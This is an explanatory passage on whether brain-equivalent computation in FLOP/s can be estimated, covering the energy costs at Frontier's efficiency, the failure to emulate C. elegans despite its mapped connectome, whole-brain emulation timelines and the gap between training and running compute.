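*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* questions whether a brain's speed can be meaningfully measured in FLOP/s, and argues that superintelligent AI would need far more energy than humanity can supply. The energy argument also depends on how many FLOP/s it takes to simulate a brain. Frontier used 21 MW to perform 1.685 exaFLOP/s. At that efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 12 kW, which is a thousand times as much as a brain uses but easy to supply. Performing 10^22 FLOP/s would take 125 GW, though newer chips using lower-precision numbers need far less.

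The worm *C. elegans* provides a more direct test of whether hardware is the main obstacle. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which researchers had mapped by 1986. At Sandberg and Bostrom's 10 operations per connection per step, and 1,000 steps per second, simulating it would take 70 megaFLOP/s, far less than an ordinary home computer can do. But in 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. A map of the connections doesn't show how strong each one is or how each neuron responds.

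No one yet has even a complete map of the human brain. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides emulation into scanning a brain and working out how its parts function. More computing power would not provide the scan or the measurements of how the parts function. *What are memories made of?* (2025) surveyed neuroscientists, whose median estimates for the first emulation were about 2045 for a worm and about 2125 for a human.

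Some researchers, including the leader of the Fudan project, are more optimistic. His paper *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI* (2023) presents whole-brain simulation as a possible route to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. His team had to estimate around 100 trillion connection parameters, so the approach still depends on how well researchers can infer them from brain scans.

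The inference is easier to defend when it concerns matching the brain's abilities, because developers can train an AI system without knowing how a brain works. Carlsmith points out that training uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. More hardware can therefore help to supply the missing software. But training takes far more computation than running the finished system. One image-recognition model needed about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Even if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to run a system as capable as a person, we can't tell from a fleet's total computing power how much training such a system would need, or whether the right data and training methods exist.
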